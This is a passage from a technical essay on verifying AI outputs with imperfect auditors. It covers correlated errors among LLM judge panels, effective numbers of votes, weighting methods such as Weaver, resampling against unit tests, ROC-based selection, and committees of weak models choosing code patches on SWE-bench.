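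The gap is far wider for the auditor with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4. The next table compares a walk that has limits at ±12 with a chain of twelve checks that stops at the first rejection. Half the patches are good, and the call counts include writing the patches. The correlated case uses the two Beta distributions from the earlier example, with ρ = 0.3.

| Rule | Bad share of releases, independent | Calls per release, independent | Bad share of releases, correlated | Calls per release, correlated |
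|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with limits at ±12 | 0.76% | 120 | 36% | 82 |
| Twelve checks, all must pass | 0.76% | 2,800 | 21% | 54 |

The chain of checks takes more than 20 times as many calls as the walk to get the same result when verdicts are independent, but when they are correlated it takes fewer calls and is more reliable. A good patch with θ = 0.95 passes all twelve checks about half the time, so the company no longer has to wait for an unlikely run of passes. Bad patches with θ = 0.6, which the walk nearly always accepts, almost never pass twelve checks in a row.

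Lengthening the plain walk leaves the bad share at 36%, because the walk accepts every bad patch with θ above one half, but lengthening the chain keeps reducing the bad share here, because good patches with θ near 1 are more common than bad ones. The improvement is slow. With 50 checks, 12% of released patches are still bad, and the company writes about 52 patches for each release. A weighted walk can also be set to require a high θ. With a threshold of 0.9, its bad share is 19%, close to that of the twelve checks. Each check added to a chain also raises the threshold, but a company that has measured how θ varies can choose the threshold of a weighted walk deliberately.

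Neither rule can remove errors that the auditor always makes. Han therefore recommends using different kinds of checks, such as a model from another family or a tool, instead of more of the same kind. In the example with f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, ten checks by one auditor leave 1.8% of released outputs bad. Five checks by each of two such auditors would leave 0.24%, but only if the outputs that fool one are no more likely than others to fool the second.

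## A panel of nine language models as judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether models from different developers miss different errors. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged every item once, at temperature zero, and the majority decided.

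Three of the four tests used language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Every item in these datasets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Each of these three tests used 1,000 items, a third each with low, medium and high annotator disagreement. The fourth test used 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct choices.

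### The effective number of votes

Count a judge's error on an item as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the errors of n judges all have variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The share of judges that are wrong about an item then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. The *effective number of votes* is the value of m that makes the two equal:

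effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

On MNLI, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or 2.56.

Kohli's r covers all items, whereas the verdict correlation ρ compares only outputs of the same true quality. The difference matters little here, because among items with the same correct label the panel was equivalent to between 1.85 and 2.40 independent votes.

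| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Expected if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Kohli calculated the expected figures for the language-inference datasets by simulating judges that vote independently but have the real judges' error rates for each correct label and each of three levels of human disagreement. A rough check supports the MNLI figure. The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and with only two labels, nine independent judges of that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 87% of the time. A third label raises this percentage by splitting the wrong votes.

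All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items they all chose the same wrong label, so even a unanimous verdict was right only 90.9% of the time. A panel therefore has its own error floor, much like a long walk with a single auditor.

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a company needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A company without labelled data could have picked GPT-4o-mini, which was right on 64.4% of the MNLI items.

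Item difficulty explains little of the shortfall. Making the simulated judges less accurate on items that people disagreed about accounted for 6.8% of the MNLI gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, since a sentence that is easy for people may still mislead all nine. The cause hardly matters to a company that needs a correct verdict, because a wrong majority does the same damage.

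Cleverer weighting didn't help much either. Weighting the judges by their accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, gave 70.7%. Weights that also used the correlations gave 72.4% but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That is too strong as a claim about accuracy, since giving all the weight to the best judge would have beaten the majority on three of the four tests. But it is hard to find good weights without many labels.

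### Disputed labels, human panels and temperature

The correct label for a disputed sentence is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority views. For 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. Disputed labels don't seem to be the main cause of the shared errors, though. Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 votes on RewardBench. The RewardBench result is weaker evidence because all nine judges leaned toward the response labelled A, which must account for some of their shared errors.

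People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favours people because the majority of annotators defines the correct label, so a mistake most of them make doesn't count as one. The size of the human advantage is therefore uncertain.

Temperature made almost no difference. Kohli reran the judges at 0.5 and got 2.17 votes. Calling each judge many times and averaging would probably make the panel look more correlated, since only the fixed errors would remain. Rewording the prompt also changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 votes.

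### Stronger judges share more errors

Kohli's judges are no longer among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Across these models and three Gemini models, errors were correlated about as strongly between judges from different developers (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). Consensus sampling can't prevent shared failures of this kind either.

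On the same 400 pairs, a panel of five small open models with two prompts each had 3.75 effective votes, but its majority was right only 60.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The three frontier judges reached 93.3%. The effective number of votes measures how much judges duplicate one another's errors, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that make the same mistakes. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues took some pairs where judges with a strong position bias favoured the correct response, and reversed which response counted as correct. The majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A company should therefore check the correlations between individual judges as well as the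 average.

### Weaver: weights from patterns of agreement

Combining auditors has worked much better in some other experiments. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe Weaver, a method first released in June 2025 that gives more weight to more accurate verifiers and needs few labelled answers to do so. Its 33 verifiers are open language models that act as judges and reward models, which developers train to score responses. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 responses to each question, and Weaver picks one in four steps:

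1. Convert every verifier's scores into accept or reject verdicts.
2. Discard verifiers whose share of acceptances is implausibly high or low.
3. Estimate t and f for each remaining verifier from how often pairs of verifiers agree.
4. Combine the verdicts with Bayes' theorem and choose the response most likely to be correct.

The last step uses the same weights as Wald's test. The third step is possible because accurate verifiers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose a share π of responses is correct and the verifiers are conditionally independent. If two verifiers have gaps g₁ and g₂ between their true- and false-acceptance rates, the covariance of their verdicts is

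c₁₂ = π(1 − π)·g₁·g₂.

Three verifiers give three such equations, which can be solved for the first gap:

g₁² = c₁₂·c₁₃/(c₂₃·π(1 − π)).

For example, if half the responses are correct and the gaps are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, then c₁₂ = 0.06, c₁₃ = 0.03 and c₂₃ = 0.02. The formula gives g₁² = 0.36, which recovers the gap of 0.6 without any labelled responses. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once. It still needs a few labelled questions, about 1% of the test set, to estimate π and set the cut-offs for acceptance.

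Weaver picked a correct response 87.7% of the time on average across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first response was correct 68.4% of the time, and a majority vote over the 100 responses gave 72.2%. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models gave only 69.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%, because none of the 100 responses to the remaining questions was correct.

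These gains depend on removing bad verifiers. In a separate comparison, Weaver's accuracy was 79.4% with every verifier and 85.2% without those that had extreme acceptance rates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had also excluded reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, a check that also requires labels.

The assumption of conditional independence is another weakness. In the example with three verifiers, suppose the second and third share some errors, raising c₂₃ from 0.02 to 0.06. The best verifier's estimated gap then falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and the second verifier's rises from 0.4 to 0.69. A correlation of about 0.18 between the two verifiers' errors, less than half the average in Kohli's panel, is enough to cause this. With 33 verifiers, one such pair would do less harm, but a large group with shared errors could still receive too much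 weight.

Weaver's verifiers seem to have been unusually diverse. The average correlation between their scores was about 0.03, and their accuracies spanned about 29 percentage points. The accuracies of Kohli's judges spanned only seven points on MNLI, so weighting them by accuracy could help little. Weaver's correlation isn't directly comparable to Kohli's, because it is between scores rather than errors. Despite the verifiers' apparent diversity, Weaver's gains shrank as it used more of them, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

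### Twenty-one configurations

A panel can be worth only a few independent votes and still be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models from different families with three prompts each. The 21 configurations checked whether the text of 12,726 artificial product listings supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the panel was worth 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

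Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between models from different families. Three judges from different families with the same prompt averaged 91.8% accuracy, while three judges from one family with different prompts averaged 89.9%.

The panel beat the best configuration by 3.1 points, but its true lead is probably smaller. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a listing's original label without review whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of listings. The panel therefore counts as right on all of those listings, and any judge that disagreed counts as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of them overturned 12 labels, and the researchers estimate that about 2.1% of all their final labels are wrong. If the best configuration was right about every mislabeled listing, correcting the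 labels would cut the panel's lead by 4.2 points, more than the whole lead. That is unlikely, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### When wrong answers scatter

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve each problem independently and took the most common answer. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 across families. By the formula, four samples from one model are worth 1.32 independent votes, and four models from different families are worth 1.66. Despite this seemingly small gap, the four models' vote was right on 70.0% of 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for a vote over 32 samples from one of them, Qwen3-235B. Part of that difference could come from stronger models on the panel, but distinct models still beat repeated samples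 by 12.5 to 16.7 points in a comparison that held the members' accuracy fixed.

The gain is so large because different wrong answers split the vote, as in MAKER's puzzle, and the formula doesn't account for this. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten choices. Auditors that can only accept or reject lack this advantage, because every wrong verdict on a bad patch is to accept it. A panel of patch auditors is therefore likely to gain less than Liu's panel of problem solvers.

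### Checking another family's work

The choice of auditor also depends on which model wrote the output. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a verifier's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the running example, the gain from one audit is 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. In experiments with 144 solver-verifier pairs, verifier gain predicted the improvement from drawing new solutions until one passed, with a limit of ten attempts.

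Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. When checking solutions from another family, models accepted more wrong ones if their own solutions to the same problems resembled the solver's.

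Some of the advantage of checking across families may reflect weaker solvers. When a strong model checks its own work, most of the solutions are already correct, which leaves little room for improvement. The false-acceptance rates are better evidence of a real bias because they cover only wrong solutions, although a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Lu and colleagues also suggest that self-checking brings small gains because reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

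Verification also helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### What another judge adds

The next table shows the average number of effective votes for panels of different sizes drawn from Kohli's judges on MNLI. It also shows the average accuracy on the product listings, where each family contributes three prompts.

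| Judges (votes) or families (accuracy) | Effective votes, MNLI | Accuracy, product listings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 89.9% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 92.7% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 93.7% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 94.6% |
| 7 | 2.09 | 95.2% |
| 9 | 2.18 | – |

Adding a second model family raised accuracy on the listings by 2.8 points, and a third raised it by another 1.0. The last two families added about 0.3 points each. A tenth judge as correlated as Kohli's nine would add only 0.03 votes and could make the panel worse. On MNLI, the majority vote became more accurate when any one of six of the nine judges was removed. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the largest gain, 1.3 points.

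A model's developer is only a rough guide to whether to add it as a judge. In Kohli's panel, errors were nearly as correlated between models from different developers (0.39) as between models from the same developer (0.44), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between frontier models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and its accuracy on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone scored 93.3%, so an added judge has to be accurate enough as well as make different errors.

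For a company that audits patches, the useful figure is the share of bad patches accepted by the first auditor that a second would reject. Suppose each auditor accepts 40% of bad patches (f = 0.4). If their errors were independent, the second would reject 60% of the bad patches that the first accepts. With a correlation of 0.07 among bad patches it would reject 56%, and with Kohli's 0.39 it would reject 37%. With a correlation of 0.68, which Liu's experiment found for repeated samples from one model, it would reject 19%. The company can measure this share by running each possible second auditor on known bad patches that the first one accepts. It can also run the second auditor on good patches to check that it doesn't reject everything.

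## Choosing code patches with imperfect tests and critics

A company can measure an auditor on bad patches only if it knows which patches are bad. Programming benchmarks use hidden tests to identify them. The auditor picks one of several programs without seeing the tests, and the experimenter then runs the tests on that program.

*Coverage* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that coverage keeps rising as a model draws more samples, but that the usual ways of picking out a correct sample don't improve as fast. Using the samples released with that paper, Iyengar finds that Llama 3 8B's coverage on a set of mathematics problems reaches 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote stays near 43%. Code looked more promising, because a company can run unit tests on each program and keep drawing until one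 passes.

### Drawing until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined this method on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The benchmarks' original unit tests served as the auditor. The much larger test suites in their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, determined which programs were really correct.

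A test suite's errors are normally fixed, meaning they recur each time the tests run. The original HumanEval tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. Stroebl and colleagues read ten wrong programs that had passed. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers. Others failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs.

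Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. This limits how much resampling can help. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't match it however many programs it writes. Several of the models tested could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

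Suppose the tests accept every good program and always accept the same 5% of bad ones. If a generator is right 20% of the time, 20% of its draws are accepted good programs and 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% are accepted bad ones, so one sixth of its accepted programs are bad. For a generator that is right 2% of the time, the figures are 2% accepted good programs and 4.9% accepted bad ones.

| Generator is right | Bad share of accepted programs | Something passes within 10 draws | Something passes within 100 draws |
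|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 17% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 2% of the time | 71% | 51% | 99.9% |

More draws change only the last two columns. Running the tests again changes nothing, because they would accept the same bad programs each time. This is the blind-spot ceiling of a chain of checks. To bring the weak generator's bad share down to 17%, the company would need tests that accept only 0.4% of bad programs instead of 5%.

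### When to stop drawing

In the example, the bad share stays constant because every task is equally hard. When tasks differ in difficulty, the share rises with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval using two kinds of task. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

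With these values, 16% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are wrong. Only tasks whose first program failed get a second attempt, and most of those tasks are hard, so 42% of the programs accepted at the second attempt are wrong. At the third attempt, 58% are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the company gets a correct program on 72% of tasks, up from 56% with one attempt, and a wrong one on the other 28%.

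The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct program does good, the company should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the company shouldn't use this generator at all. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number directly from programs sampled from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was never above five, even with no penalty for extra samples. When wrong programs did little harm, the best number was much higher for Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

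Most of the wrong acceptances came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than 10% of the programs that passed were wrong. A company could raise the ceiling by writing better tests for such tasks. But people who knew the correct solution wrote the original tests, and a company fixing a new bug may not have tests as good. If a language model writes the tests, they may also reject correct programs.

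### What the ROC curve determines

A test suite has one pair of acceptance rates, but a company that uses a scoring auditor can choose the minimum score for acceptance. Raising this threshold lowers both t and f. The *ROC curve* plots t against f for every possible threshold. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a given question and generator, the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of two common selectors. *Rejection sampling* draws outputs until one scores above the threshold, and *best-of-N* draws N outputs and picks the highest-scoring one.

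For rejection sampling, the result follows from the factor t/f by which an acceptance multiplies the odds. On the graph, t/f is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. As the threshold rises, the point slides toward the origin and t/f approaches the slope of the curve there, m. If the generator is right with probability p, accuracy approaches

pm/(pm + 1 − p).

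The tests in the earlier example have t = 1 and f = 0.05, so m = 20. With p = 0.2, the formula gives 83%, which is consistent with the bad share of 17%.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows, because the highest of many scores comes from the extreme top of the range, as does any output that passes a very strict threshold. Dorner and colleagues find that, with a limited budget, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always makes an output more likely to be good. For instance, if only the top tenth of outputs pass the threshold, rejection sampling takes ten draws on average and always returns one of those outputs. Best-of-ten also takes ten draws, but 35% of the time none of them is in the top tenth. However, rejection sampling requires the company to know where the threshold lies for each question, and one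 question may take 40 draws.

The limit can't be inferred from results with a few draws. Suppose two auditors have the same acceptance rates at a lenient threshold but different rates at a strict one, and the generator is right 20% of the time.

| Auditor and threshold | t | f | Average draws | Correct releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either auditor, lenient | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 50% |
| First auditor, strict | 0.2 | 0.002 | 24 | 96% |
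| Second auditor, strict | 0.2 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 50% |

A company that tries both auditors with three draws sees no difference between them. With more draws, the first auditor is nearly always right, while the second doesn't improve. The company has to label outputs with very high scores to tell the auditors apart. Dorner and colleagues confirmed their predictions in experiments with Qwen and Llama models on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500.

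The verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured in a single round predicted the benefit of resampling, and predicted it better for ten attempts than for three. This is compatible with Dorner and colleagues' warning, which applies when a larger budget goes into a stricter threshold. Lu and colleagues' verifiers only accepted or rejected, so t and f stayed the same regardless of the number of attempts.

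The best threshold for real patches also depends on the budget. Iyengar studied a coding agent with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs and feature requests from real software projects. The auditor, a language model, scored each patch without running it. With one patch per task, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the auditor rejected some correct patches and the agent had no others to submit. Iyengar's method for planning budgets used no auditor for one patch, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

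Like the judge in Landesberg's experiment, this auditor looked more accurate when outputs were compared across tasks than within one task. It scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but only 75% of the time when both were for the same task.

### A committee of weak models

A more optimistic result appeared in May 2026. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models*, used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, both to write patches for SWE-bench Verified and to choose among them. The paper's later version has the title *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. The procedure for each task has four steps:

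1. Eight separate runs of the model explore the software project and each write a patch.
2. Critics judge each patch five times, and the system drops any patch that no critic vote supports.
3. Comparators judge every remaining pair in both orders. A patch wins a pair only if it wins in both orders.
4. The system releases the patch with the most wins.

A single run, separate from the eight patches, solved 67.0% of the tasks. The committee, choosing among the eight, solved 76.4%, about as many as one attempt by Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. A perfect selector would have solved 79.0%, because the other tasks had no correct patch among the eight. Choosing one of the eight at random would have solved 68.4%, so the committee's selection gained 8.0 of a possible 10.6 points.

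Nearly all of the gain came from the comparators. The committee solved 76.4% of the 500 tasks with the critics and 75.8% without them, a difference of three tasks. Requiring all five critic votes lowered the result to 76.0%, because the stricter rule also dropped some correct patches. A knockout bracket without critics solved 74.6%.

Repeating the comparisons helped very little. The comparators alone solved 75.5% of tasks with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen, so the remaining mistakes were mostly ones they repeated from vote to vote. Needing few votes also kept selection cheap. Writing eight patches cost about $0.90 per task, and three votes per pair added $0.20.

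The committee failed on 118 tasks. On 13 of them, it did not choose a correct patch that was available, and on the other 105, there was no correct patch to choose. A ninth or a hundredth patch might have solved some of those 105. Others may be blind spots of the generator, where its chance of writing a correct patch is practically zero and only a different model, prompt or tool would help.

### Why more proposals can't create a critic

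Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the ability to write good candidates isn't enough to recognise them. In their construction, a task has M possible patches, exactly one of which is bad. The generator writes each patch equally often, whichever one is bad.

With M = 10, the generator produces a good patch 90% of the time, so a few draws almost certainly include one. But a critic given only the patches and unlimited further samples gets the same input whichever of the ten patches is bad. If it always rejects patch 3, for example, it is right in one of the ten cases and wrong in the other nine. Averaged over the ten cases, any critic with this input rejects the bad patch exactly as often as it rejects a good one, so t = f. For the same reason, a comparator does no better than a coin flip.

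The critic needs information that depends on which patch is bad. Running the code, checking a proof or checking types can supply it. A reviewer's knowledge of programming can too, because an actual patch contains more information than a number from 1 to 10. The proof rules out a critic that learns only from the generator's samples, but it doesn't show how much a model can tell by reading a patch.

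In the SWE-bench experiment, the selector apparently judged patches only by reading them. The paper lists visible tests and execution traces among the evidence for critics, but the published prompts contain only the issue, cut off at 2,000 characters, and the patch. The useful signal therefore came from what GPT-5.4 nano had learned about code. Execution played a part earlier, because the runs that wrote the patches could work inside the project.

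If the critics never reject a good patch and all votes are independent, the probability that a bad patch beats an available good one is at most

k² · e^(−βm − 2rσ²).

Here k is the number of patches, m the number of critic votes per patch and r the number of comparator votes per pair. A critic vote rejects a bad patch with probability β, and a comparator prefers the good patch with probability 1/2 + σ. This bound can't explain the experiment's success. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured σ = 0.09 for another model, Qwen3.6-27B, when it had access to the project while comparing patches. At that σ, with eight patches and no critics, the bound requires about 540 votes per pair to guarantee an error below 1%. The GPT-5.4 nano comparators stopped improving after about three votes, so hundreds of votes would be unlikely to reduce the error as much as the bound implies.

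### Stronger generators make subtler errors

A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but an auditor is more likely to miss each one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The checkers were given only the text of the question and the solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator.

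The stronger generator's mistakes weren't just on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems they all sometimes got wrong, using one wrong solution from each generator. In the solutions they read, weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

This pattern favours weaker generators when a company filters their work. For example, if the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions from both models, filtering could raise a weak generator's accuracy from 50% to 74%, but a strong one's only from 70% to 72%. When GPT-4o checked solutions to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering reduced Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The lead usually shrank less across whole sets of problems.

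Unit tests have the same weakness. Iyengar recalculated false-acceptance rates for 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more errors among the accepted programs of weaker models, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many wrong ones the model writes. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at these rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's.

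For auditors that give scores, a stricter threshold may solve part of the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would produce. The reward models had mostly given the larger model higher scores overall. The comparison covers only two models from one family, and a company can't adjust a test suite this way.

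### What the auditor can observe

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tried their method on other tasks and models. The table shows how often comparators were right when they preferred one candidate, and how much of the gap between an average candidate and perfect selection the system closed.

| Task | What the comparators saw | Right when they chose | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Problem and solution | 98% | 85% |
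| School mathematics | Problem and solution | 97% | 77% |
| Programming contests | Problem and program | 78% | 46% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B patches | Issue and patch | 56% | 24% |
| The same patches | Issue, patch and access to the project | 63% | 40% |

A judge of a mathematics solution has everything it needs in the text and can solve the problem itself, but whether a patch works depends on code outside the patch. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in the models used, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which cover the same patches. Access to the project raised the share from 24% to 40%, but most of the gap remained.

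Comparators that read only the patch closed 69% of the gap with GPT-5.4 nano's patches. They closed only 27% with Gemma 4 31B's, where choosing the shortest patch did slightly better. The benefit of an auditor therefore depends both on what it can observe and on whether that particular auditor can see the generator's mistakes.

When a program can check the whole requirement, a committee of models is unnecessary. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the first proposal was right 59.5% of the time. Both the committee and a simple plan checker raised this to 99.0%, but the committee used more than six times as many tokens. On a set of hard formal proof problems, the committee read five proofs per problem without running Lean, the program that checks them, and chose a correct one for 25.0% of problems. Running Lean on the same proofs would have raised this to 32.3%.

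Tools can also make a model auditor better at rejecting wrong answers. *T1* (2025) adds tool-based checks to small verifiers. It proves that filtering out more wrong answers raises best-of-N accuracy in a simplified case where half of all outputs are correct.

A selector can make results worse if it selects for the wrong quality. On CommonGen, which requires text that uses a given set of concepts, the first proposal met the requirement 80.5% of the time, but the committee's choice among five proposals met it only 73.0% of the time. The comparators apparently selected responses for other qualities.

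Running code gives strong evidence, but only about the inputs that the tests contain. The tests in Stroebl and colleagues' study ran each program and still missed the error with decimals. A critic that reads the program could catch the conversion to integers, although it might miss a fault that appears only when the code runs. Suppose a critic rejects half of the bad programs that pass the tests in the earlier example, and no good ones. The share of accepted programs that are bad then falls from 17% to 9% for the generator that is right 20% of the time, and from 71% to 55% for the one that is right 2% of the time.

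The pessimistic and optimistic studies also measure success differently. The committee came close to perfect selection, yet 23.6% of the patches it released were wrong. When no patch passed the critics, it still released the one with the most support. To avoid releasing a wrong patch on the 105 tasks that had no correct one, it would have needed critics that could reject all eight patches. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B as a critic of patches, it accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones.
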